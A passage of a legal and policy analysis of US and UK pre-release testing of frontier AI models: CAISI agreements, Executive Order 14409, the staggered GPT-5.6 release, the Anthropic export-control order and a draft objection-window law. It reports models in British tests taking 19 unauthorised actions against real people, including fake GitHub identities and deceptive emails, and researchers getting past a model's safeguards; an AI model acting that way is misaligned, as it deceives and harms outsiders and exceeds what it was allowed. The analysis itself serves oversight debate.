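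The Trump administration kept the programme and renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the earlier ones to reflect the administration's priorities. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first.

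Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Testers want to know what a publicly sold model that may refuse to write malicious code could do if someone got past the refusal. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, and specialists from other agencies can take part. Some of the 40 or so evaluations covered unreleased advanced models.

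Neither announcement specifies how long before release CAISI must get a model. For the example model, access could begin in July or in the last week of August. The announcements also mention no duty to wait for the results or act on them, and NIST describes the changes that follow from testing as "voluntary product improvements". If CAISI found a serious danger on 28 August, it could tell the developer and other agencies, but the developer could still release the model on 1 September.

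CAISI has also published information about models' capabilities, which puts some pressure on developers. But in June 2026, the White House issued a directive curbing the unit, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal.

### Testing in Britain

The UK's AI Security Institute also tests frontier models with their developers' cooperation, but it has no statutory power to delay a release. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes the institute's July 2026 cybersecurity tests of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute deliberately gave the models internet access and turned off important filters against cyber misuse. The models then took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. These included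 creating fake identities on GitHub and sending deceptive emails. The institute said the 19 actions came from a few connected behaviours and were not separate incidents.

A developer's notice might never have revealed this behaviour. But the tests affected outsiders, and the institute is now building network controls and real-time monitoring. A law that gave a regulator 30 days to test a model would need to require similar precautions. The July tests also came too late to inform OpenAI's decision to begin a limited preview of GPT-5.6 in June.

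### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after Anthropic announced in April that its Mythos model had powerful hacking abilities. Most of the order concerns defence against cyberattacks. It told officials to set up a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, and to help operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including advanced models where appropriate. Early access to a model could also help defenders find weaknesses before attackers have the model.

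Section 3 of *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) deals with new models. It gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

This trigger depends on what a model can do rather than on its training compute, so a developer would find it much harder to predict. The company in the example could not run a secret benchmark itself, and officials could not measure the model's final capabilities until training ended in July. The benchmark also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would presumably fall below the threshold.

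Officials also had to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer could ask whether a model was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and help choose those partners. Because 30 days is a maximum, a developer that offered two days would still be within the terms of the order. The period is counted back from the date the partners get access, not the public release. In the example, trusted partners get the model on 1 August, so a full 30 days would begin on 2 July, the day after training ends and 61 days before the public launch.

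The order adds that nothing in Section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore cannot use Section 3 as authority for such a requirement, but they keep their powers under other laws, including any power to block a release. Ten days later the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, against two Anthropic models.

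The order could not have supported a mandatory system in any case. Just Security, a law and policy journal, points out that the order invokes no specific statute and argues that the courts would immediately have stopped a permit requirement without one. The order's final section also denies anyone a right to enforce it against the government, so a developer could not sue under the order over a designation it thought mistaken.

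### From 90 days to 30

The administration had considered compulsory testing in the spring. According to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026), one plan would have required the Pentagon to test models used by federal, state and local governments. That would have controlled which models governments could use without restricting what developers could sell to everyone else.

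A draft order in May would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before other trusted partners got it. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026) recounts that Trump called off a planned signing in May and signed a revised order in June. BGR identifies the shorter window and a consulting role for the Secretary of Commerce as the two notable changes from the May draft. The changes suggest the length of the government's access was in dispute, but they don't establish why Trump called off the signing.

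Ninety days before 1 August is 3 May, when the example model was only about half trained. To give the government a full 90 days with the finished model, the developer would have had to keep it from its partners until 29 September, four weeks after the planned public release. With a 30-day window, the partners could have had it on 31 July.

### The unpublished framework

The White House said in early August that it had completed the framework on time, but it would not reveal the contents. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and that the benchmark and the threshold for covered models are both classified. On 4 August officials went over the framework with a group of companies, which agreed to it, according to Nolan. Sources told Axios that the White House had no plans to publish it (*White House plans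 to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that it was still unpublished on 10 September. It remained unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear even which models the framework covers.

Outsiders therefore know about the framework mainly from unnamed sources. Nolan reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, though a person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either "state-of-the-art capabilities" or "national security risks". Officials reportedly want a version as close to launch as possible, and several parts of the administration would share the review.

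A near-final version provides better evidence than the half-trained model that Biden's proposed rule would have covered in May, but it makes a 30-day review harder to schedule. If the example developer needed until 20 July to finish its safeguards, the review would end on 19 August, and the trusted partners would get the model 18 days late.

Nolan also cites a report that reviewers would keep submitted models in high-security environments and that "employees would be limited from accessing models". She takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If she is right, the framework would restrict internal deployment, which no EU or state notification duty does. The example developer, whose staff started using the model on 1 July, would then have to limit that use soon afterwards.

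The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. If so, the government would have no window to review these models before release, even though nobody can recall them afterward. An exemption would spare their developers a delay, but Nolan reports a worry that customers might prefer closed models that look government-approved. Before the August meeting, Semafor noted that companies outside it might have to decide whether to opt in to a framework they had not seen.

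### The request to stagger GPT-5.6

Before the order, the government had tried to influence who could use a model. Anthropic had shared a preview of Mythos with about 50 organisations that were using it to find and fix software flaws. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that in spring 2026 the White House opposed a plan to add 70 more, citing national security and doubts that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both them and the government.

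In late June, US officials asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a short list of trusted partners. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, traces the request to conversations with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview.

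OpenAI launched the preview on 26 June and said publicly that it was limiting access at the government's request. Altman wrote that the company had planned an open launch that day. On 8 July the administration gave the "green light" for a broad release, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The public therefore waited at least 12 days longer than OpenAI had planned.

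The restriction lasted less than half as long as a 30-day objection window, but in practice it worked more like an approval regime, because OpenAI opened broad access only after officials had agreed. Legally, OpenAI could apparently have released the model to everyone on 26 June, since no one has pointed to an order that forbade it.

### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

The next federal step was less demanding for developers. On 29 September Trump and six technology executives signed a one-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The White House calls it the Accord on Super Intelligence, "Super Intelligence" being its new name for AI. The executives came from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign.

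Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the text at length. Each company promises four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, including whether it hacks into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and ensures the company fixes any problems.

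All the reports stay within the company or go to its auditor. The published terms do not require a company to tell the government about a model or hold one back. The example developer could sign the commitment, follow it and release its model on 1 September without contacting an official.

Trump called the commitment "morally binding". Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes it as voluntary, and *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, finds no formal enforcement mechanism. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, treats the accord as a reversal of the June order, because the White House had moved from examining models before release to endorsing what Trump called self-policing. However, the two policies can coexist, and the June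 order remained in place.

The commitment allows that lawmakers may one day turn its steps into law. Trump has since created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, with recommendations due around 1 February 2027. Its head, Jay Clayton, said in October that it was considering mandatory incident reports. But he wanted the government to stay informed without "holding people back", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. Such a requirement sounds like another notification duty without a waiting period.

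### How the arrangements compare with a notify-and-wait rule

The table compares the four arrangements with the five parts of a notify-and-wait rule. The entries for the June framework draw on the order and press reports because the framework itself is secret.

| Part | CAISI agreements | June framework | GPT-5.6 request | Joint Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A major new model from a company with an agreement | NSA designation, if the developer takes part | Officials' concern about one model | Training or deploying frontier models |
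| Information | The model, often with fewer safeguards | A near-final model | OpenAI's plans and the model's capabilities | Reports to the board, none to government |
| Waiting period | None announced | Up to 30 days before partners get access, by agreement | At least 12 days of limited access | None |
| Power to object | None | None in the order | No formal power, but officials approved customers | None |
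| If the government stays silent | Release can go ahead | Release can go ahead | Broad release apparently stayed on hold | Release can go ahead |

On paper, the June framework comes closest to a waiting period because it has a trigger, gives the government strong evidence and allows time to examine it. But a developer can decline to take part, or apparently leave early, without breaking the law. The order also gives officials no grounds to object at the end of the 30 days. Developers that take part do so because they want the government's help or goodwill, or fear what might happen if they refuse.

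The GPT-5.6 request delayed a release more effectively than any notification duty described so far, although it had the weakest legal basis. OpenAI had reason to take it seriously because, two weeks before the preview, the export-control order had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. No public evidence shows that officials threatened OpenAI with the same treatment, but the earlier order may have made a threat unnecessary.

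### Flexibility or pressure without rules

Supporters of voluntary arrangements like that they can change as fast as the technology. The Cato Institute praises the Joint Commitment for letting companies choose their own auditors and for avoiding rigid rules written in advance. It adds that the Federal Trade Commission might punish a company that broke its public promises. This could give the commitment some force, but it would not create a waiting period, because the companies did not promise to wait. The June framework does include a review window, but the public has never seen that promise, so it would be harder to bring a case that a company misled the public by breaking it.

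The GPT-5.6 case also gives some support to the flexibility argument. Officials had a specific worry about one model, and they lifted the restriction in less than two weeks. A statutory waiting period would have covered every model above a threshold.

Critics object that nobody outside the government could tell what OpenAI had to do to end the delay. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of the preview, argues that even the administration did not seem to know which safety standards would satisfy it. The August framework has not resolved that complaint, because its threshold is classified and its text is unpublished. The Next Web calls the result a "de facto gating mechanism" that companies cannot publicly evaluate or challenge. Axios' *AI+ Government* had already described a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear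 rules.

Secret criteria also make favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, warns that a president could hold back one company's model while letting a competitor's through, or give early access to political allies. It cites no actual cases of either. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute reaches a similar conclusion. Nolan quotes him as calling the framework a "de facto licensing regime".

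These critics do not all want the government to do less. The Center for American Progress accepts that officials may sometimes need to restrict a model, and wants Congress to give them temporary power to do so, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill on frontier AI oversight, wants a civilian agency to do the work in public view. Even Cato, which likes the Joint Commitment, complains that it does not limit when the government may intervene or what tools the government may use.

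The critics have a strong case on GPT-5.6 but a much weaker one on CAISI's testing, which appears to leave the release decision to the developer. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI had no published standard to meet, no deadline for officials to decide and, as far as is known, no formal decision to appeal. It could have refused the request and fought any order that followed, but that would have risked a longer delay. In US merger review, by contrast, officials face a deadline and companies can go to a judge.

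## The June 2026 export-control order against two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national access to its two newest models without a licence. Anthropic withdrew both models from all its users. The order lasted 18 days. It was legally binding, whereas the government only asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6.

### From release to restoration

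Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share an underlying model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was available to the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of it. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the weakness could make the model work as a cyberweapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the weakness was narrow and exposed only minor software flaws. It later reported that, in its own tests, several less capable models had found the same flaws.

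Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report, says the letter required a licence "until further notice" for any transfer of the models abroad or to a "foreign person" anywhere. The restrictions applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

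Lutnick's order did not bar Americans in the United States from using the models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that night.

After two weeks of talks, Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June. It let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to organisations on an approved list, to their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported more than 100 approved American institutions. Fable 5 remained restricted, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

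On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day. Anthropic had added a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also increased the number of harmless coding requests that were blocked. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* said it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

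### "Is informed" letters and deemed exports

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which proposed the 2024 reporting rule, also administers US export controls. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives it this power, and the Export Administration Regulations contain the detailed rules. These rules cover goods, software and "technology", which roughly means the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item.

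Companies can usually find out from published rules whether they need a licence. In an "is informed" letter, BIS privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for particular transactions. The requirement takes effect at once, without public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that BIS has regularly used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, often before publishing broader rules. BIS had never before used one to cut off every foreign national's access to an AI model.

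A "deemed export" can happen inside the United States. If an engineer in Texas shows controlled chip designs to an Indian colleague on a work visa, this legally counts as an export to India. The rule exempts US permanent residents and some people with protected status, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports*.

Lutnick cited two provisions. One of them, section 744.22 of the regulations, lets BIS require a licence for specific exports if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries. Officials presume that applications under this section should be denied, so Anthropic could not have expected to get a licence just by filing the right forms.

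The other provision, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), concerns emerging and foundational technologies essential to national security. It allows interim controls, including an "is informed" letter, but only on technologies the government has already identified through an interagency process with a public comment period. On 18 June four House members sent Lutnick a letter, published by Rep. Liccardo's office as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), asking whether he had followed the required process.

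Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, partly answered that question at a House hearing in July. He testified that the order had neither gone through nor needed an interagency review, S&P Global (2026) reports. He said the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but BIS does not need their approval to send an "is informed" letter. His answer works for section 744.22, which mentions no other agency, but is much weaker for section 4817, because officials would still have had to identify the technology before BIS could control it.

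### Whether answering a prompt releases technology

Lutnick's order treated access to the running Fable 5 model as an export, even though the model's weights stay on servers under Anthropic's control. Users send requests over the internet and get answers back.

BIS defines a "release" as an inspection that reveals technology or source code to a foreign person, or a spoken or written exchange of that technology or code. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not enough to count as a release. Three BIS opinions on cloud software, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, found no export when a customer uses software remotely without receiving its technology or source code, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

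Congress also seems to have assumed that BIS lacked this power. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. The bill would be largely unnecessary if BIS could already regulate such use.

The deemed-export rule covers only releases inside the United States, so it doesn't apply to users abroad. To restrict their access under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, the government would have to show an "actual shipment or transmission" of a controlled item out of the country, and only Fable 5's answers leave the country, not the model itself.

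The government could reply that access can amount to a slow release of the model. In a process called distillation, a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused foreign developers, including DeepSeek, of doing this. But Harvard Law Review compares distillation to reverse engineering. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work backwards from it to the source code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make a model's answer a controlled release.

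Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, suggests that an answer might itself be "technology" if it contained information necessary to develop or use something the regulations control, such as software for a cyberattack. This theory avoids the dispute over release, because the user receives the answer. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any controlled items that their answers would help someone make. The theory would hardly justify stopping a foreign customer from using Fable 5 for an unrelated task, such as translating a letter.

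The government would have had a stronger legal case if it had controlled only the models' weights, which Rozenshtein calls the cleanest fit for export law. The Biden administration had written such a control in January 2025, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. A control on weights would not have kept foreign customers from using Fable 5, however. It would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of those needed to repair the safeguards.

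### Whether the military-intelligence rule covers all foreign nationals

BIS's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* concerns the intelligence and reconnaissance branches of the armed forces of Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, along with those of a further group of countries that includes Cuba, Iran and North Korea. Lutnick's order was broader and applied equally to a Canadian lawyer and a Russian intelligence officer.

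The government's best answer is that the section also covers the risk of "diversion". A Russian officer could open an account under a false name or get help from someone in a third country, and Anthropic might never know. Semafor had reported American concern that Mythos had been given to partners too closely linked to China. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the finding of risk some factual basis, though it calls a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

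The diversion argument could justify restrictions well beyond the named countries, but it does not easily explain why Lutnick's order left American users unrestricted, since an officer who can pose as a Canadian can also pose as an American. Section 744.22 also allows a licence requirement for "specific exports", a phrase that does not naturally describe access by nearly everyone outside the United States.

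### Whether Fable 5 was already published

The regulations do not cover software that a company has made available to the public without restricting its further distribution. BIS's *§ 734.7 Published* gives the example of a subscription open to anyone who wants to buy the information. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and Harvard Law Review calls the exception for published software a "plausible out" for the company.

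The objection that Anthropic published access to Fable 5, and not the model itself, weakens the government's argument about release. Subscribers received answers, with no copy of the software that they could pass on. If they never received the model's technology, it is hard to see what Anthropic exported to them. If they did, Anthropic had made it available to almost anyone willing to subscribe, which looks much more like publication.

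The government might avoid this dilemma by arguing that only someone who distils the model receives its technology. That argument would support controlling large-scale copying, but not banning ordinary use. The dilemma doesn't arise for Mythos 5, because Anthropic never offered it to the public.

The exception would matter most for an open-weight model. Once a developer posts the weights for anyone to download without restrictions, the model probably counts as published and falls outside the regulations. BIS would therefore have to act before release, when it may not know enough about the model to justify a letter.

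### Legion Legaltech v. United States

Legion LegalTech, an American litigation technology company, sued the government in the federal district court in Washington on 23 June, raising some of these doubts. The company had built its platform on Anthropic's Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion asked the judge to vacate the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction against enforcement.

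Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion also argued that the model and its answers were "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some trade restrictions. Harvard Law Review says that the export regulations lack this protection, but section 4817 includes it, so the Commerce Secretary may not use that section to control anything the protection covers.

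Lutnick withdrew the controls seven days after Legion sued. Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, as its lawyers confirm in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. No judge ruled on whether the order was lawful, so the government's reading of the regulations remains untested. Another short order could easily end before a court rules on it.

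The order was probably unlawful as applied to most foreign users, because both the release argument and the worldwide reach of the military-intelligence rule stretch the text. But judges often defer to the executive on national security, and Rozenshtein found the legal framework at least "facially plausible" shortly after the order.

### How the order differed from an objection window

Lutnick acted three days after release, when customers were already using the models. A 30-day objection window would have had to open by 10 May for a launch on 9 June, and it might not have prevented the dispute. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the company, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable 5's safeguards before launch. Officials apparently acted on a weakness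 that this testing had missed. A regulator with an objection window would therefore still need power to act after release, as the merger agencies have.

The order had no fixed end date, and Anthropic could not lawfully resume foreign access if officials simply stayed silent. It was therefore an approval regime, imposed on one company after its product was on sale. The wait was 18 days, shorter than a 30-day window, but on 12 June neither Anthropic nor its customers could know how long it would be.

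BIS had also not published a standard for judging whether a model was too dangerous to export. The four House members asked what evidence Lutnick had relied on, whether other models had the same capability and what would persuade him to lift the restrictions. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could set out technical thresholds in a public category of its control list. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a way to score weaknesses in safeguards. Under its proposal, the score would depend on how much capability a weakness adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use in an attack and how easy it is to discover.

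Anthropic had no hearing before the order took effect, and said officials had given it only "verbal evidence" of the weakness. Kessler told the House committee that BIS had acted on an evaluation of the risks and that CAISI makes such assessments. But Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Officials have not publicly explained why, if that is true, the old safeguards justified a worldwide restriction.

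Anthropic said that officials should be able to stop unsafe deployments under a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Two days before the order, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory testing by qualified outsiders, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. He also wanted the government to be able to block models that outside assessment found unacceptably risky, with protections against political favouritism.

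When the controls ended, Anthropic promised to give the government more early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards. In his letter of 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, Lutnick had already mentioned a commitment to work with the government on releases. An export order can therefore give officials influence over later releases even after they withdraw it.

### Official statements about using the power again

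At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward, since the executive order of 2 June set up only a voluntary review system. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not go through that system. A developer that declines a review therefore has reason to fear an "is informed" letter.

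Emil Michael, the vice chair of the White House's AI task force, has since said that the government would probably use export controls again against a company that did not "cooperate", according to the Cato Institute. But section 744.22 requires an unacceptable risk of diversion, which is different from a refusal to cooperate. A letter sent merely to punish a company for declining a voluntary review would be easier to challenge than the one Anthropic received.

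BIS could in theory send such a letter to each frontier developer before that developer's next launch. Each company would then need permission to serve foreign users, but a company able to verify its users' nationality could still release its model to Americans immediately.

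## What a federal objection window would need in law

A federal agency would need a new law to hold back every frontier model from Americans as well as foreigners for a fixed period. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which governs how agencies make rules and decide cases, limits an agency's binding rules and orders to the authority Congress has given it. An agency therefore cannot impose a waiting period merely because no law forbids one.

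### Why an older statute would not be enough

A president who did not want to wait for Congress could look for the authority in a law written for another purpose. The Supreme Court made that much harder in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Environmental Protection Agency had relied on a rarely used part of the Clean Air Act to set emission limits that would have shifted electricity production from coal towards gas, wind and solar power. The Court held that an agency claiming a power of such economic and political significance must point to clear authorisation from Congress. This requirement is the major questions doctrine, which Mehra raised against Biden's compute reports.

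A waiting period based on the Defense Production Act would very probably fail this test, because the section behind those reports covers only gathering information. The Court also counted it against the EPA that Congress had repeatedly declined to enact a similar scheme. Members of Congress have proposed several bills to restrict model releases, and none has become law, so a judge could reason the same way.

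*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended the courts' forty-year practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. If the Commerce Department argued that a duty to report implies a duty to wait, a judge would not have to accept that reading, even if it was reasonable. Congress can still expressly leave a detail to an agency, and courts then check mainly that the agency has stayed within its limits. A new law could safely let an agency define a "substantial modification" of a model, for example, but Congress should put the waiting requirement in the statute itself.

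Congress also has to avoid leaving too much to the agency. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the charges that the Federal Communications Commission collects from telecoms companies to subsidise phone and internet services, because Congress had supplied an "intelligible principle" setting out the policy to pursue and the limits of the agency's power. The Court has not struck down a federal law for lacking such a principle since 1935. An objection window with defined harms and a fixed length would very probably pass this test. A law that only directed officials to block "unsafe" models would be more exposed, especially since three justices dissented in 2025.

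### A sample clause

Put in plain words, a law creating an objection window might contain these provisions:

1. The law covers any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any later version that counts as a substantial modification under the agency's rules.
2. Before release, the developer must file the model's training compute, test results for the finished model, a description of its safeguards and a planned release date. It must also give the agency access to the model.
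3. The agency has five days to list anything missing. If it lists nothing, the notice counts as complete from the day it arrived. Otherwise, the notice is complete when the developer supplies what was missing.
4. The developer may not release the model until 30 days after the notice is complete. The agency may stop the clock once, by sending written questions, and the clock starts again when the developer answers them.
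5. The agency may forbid or limit the release for up to 90 days. It must show by substantial evidence that the release would create a serious risk of mass casualties or of more than $1 billion in damage, and that no milder condition would be enough.
6. If the agency does not object in time, the developer may release the model.
7. The agency may suspend a model for up to 45 days, before or after release, if such harm is imminent.
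8. The developer must tell the agency before its own staff start using the model. It does not have to wait, but the agency's emergency power covers this use.
9. A developer that releases a model early faces a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and a court may order it to withdraw the model.

The compute threshold matches the one in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill introduced in July. The bill would let officials raise the threshold but not lower it. However, developers keep finding ways to get more capability from less training, so an agency might need to lower the threshold or cover smaller models that do well on dangerous tasks.

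The FRONTIER Act would also require large developers to file a disclosure statement each year. A developer that did not file could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model. The statement would identify the company, its offices, its main owners and the people for officials to contact. It would not describe any model, so it could not serve as the notice for an objection window.

The standard for objecting is probably the hardest part to write. The FRONTIER Act contains two possible standards. Independent evaluators would judge whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk far enough that a model's expected benefits outweighed it. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model only if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", defined in the bill as a present or impending one. The imminence test suits an emergency order but not an objection window. Officials might have strong evidence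 that criminals would misuse a model within a year of its release, yet struggle to call the danger imminent while the model was still on the developer's own servers. Weighing benefits against risks avoids this problem, but officials would have to put a value on benefits such as faster medical research, and a company could dispute almost any figure. Under the sample clause, officials would not have to value benefits, because they would consider only whether there was a serious risk of very large harm.

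The provision on internal use is a compromise. A company's staff need to use a new model to test it, so a ban on internal use during the 30 days would delay the tests that the agency wants to see. Without any restriction, a developer could use a dangerous model internally for months. The FRONTIER Act addresses this by letting emergency orders cover development and internal use as well as release.

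A fine alone would not be enough to enforce the wait. The $10 million a day figure is the FRONTIER Act's maximum fine for breaching an emergency order, according to Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in about $55 million a day and might decide that an early launch was worth the fine. A court order to withdraw the model would be harder to ignore, and the FRONTIER Act would make wilful violations of an emergency order a crime. The sample clause should require the government to sue for the fine in court. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that defendants were entitled to a jury when the Securities and Exchange Commission sought civil penalties for fraud, and developers could claim the same right.

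### The example model under the sample clause

The developer in the example tells the agency on 30 June that its staff will start using the model the next day. It spends the first weeks of July testing the finished model and files its notice on 20 July. On 24 July the agency replies that the cybersecurity test results are missing. The developer completes the notice by supplying them on 29 July, so the earliest release date is 28 August.

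On 14 August, 16 days into the period, officials pause it to ask how the safeguards would prevent attacks on power grids. The developer answers on 21 August. The remaining 14 days then run until 4 September, three days after the planned public launch.

The delay would be much longer for the trusted partners, who were due to get the model on 1 August. They would wait 34 days if their access counts as release. Congress could exempt partners who receive a model mainly to test it, as the FRONTIER Act does in its definition of "deploy". Partners who wanted to use the model in their own businesses would still have to wait.

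If the agency says nothing more, the developer can release the model to everyone on 4 September. If the agency instead shows on 3 September that ordinary users could get past the safeguards and attack a power grid, it could hold the model back until 2 December or let the release go ahead without the features that would make the attack possible. The developer could shorten the delay by fixing the safeguards.

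### Rules, licences and hearings

Before the window could work fully, the agency would have to write rules, for example on which tests a notice must include. The Administrative Procedure Act generally requires an agency to publish a proposed rule, invite comments, consider them and explain its final choice. The FRONTIER Act applies this procedure to all its rules and gives officials 180 days to finish the main ones. That schedule is ambitious. In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that only required reporting, and it had not finished that rule 131 days later, when Trump revoked the order behind it. Congress could avoid a long delay by putting the threshold and the 30-day period in the statute, as the sample clause does.

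The choice of agency affects which procedural protections developers get. The Administrative Procedure Act exempts military and foreign affairs functions from its rulemaking requirements. The NSA, which would review models under Representative Gottheimer's bill, is part of the Defense Department and could claim this exemption unless Congress ruled it out. Congress has also exempted export-control decisions from most of the Act, including its provisions on court review, so Anthropic had fewer protections in June than a company facing an ordinary regulator.

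It is also unclear whether clearance under an objection window would count as a licence. The Administrative Procedure Act defines a licence broadly, to include an approval, a registration or any "other form of permission". An approval regime clearly fits that definition. An objection window fits it less well, because the developer may release once the period ends without an official giving permission. But a letter that ended the wait early, or allowed release on conditions, would look very much like permission.

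If clearance counts as a licence under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency that wants to suspend or withdraw it after release must normally first give the developer written notice of the problem and a chance to fix it. The Act makes exceptions for wilful violations and for cases in which public health, interest or safety requires faster action. An agency facing an imminent cyberattack could use the safety exception, but it might have to defend that choice in court. Congress could avoid that dispute by stating that clearance is not a licence and that officials may act later on new evidence, much as the merger agencies can still sue after their waiting period expires.

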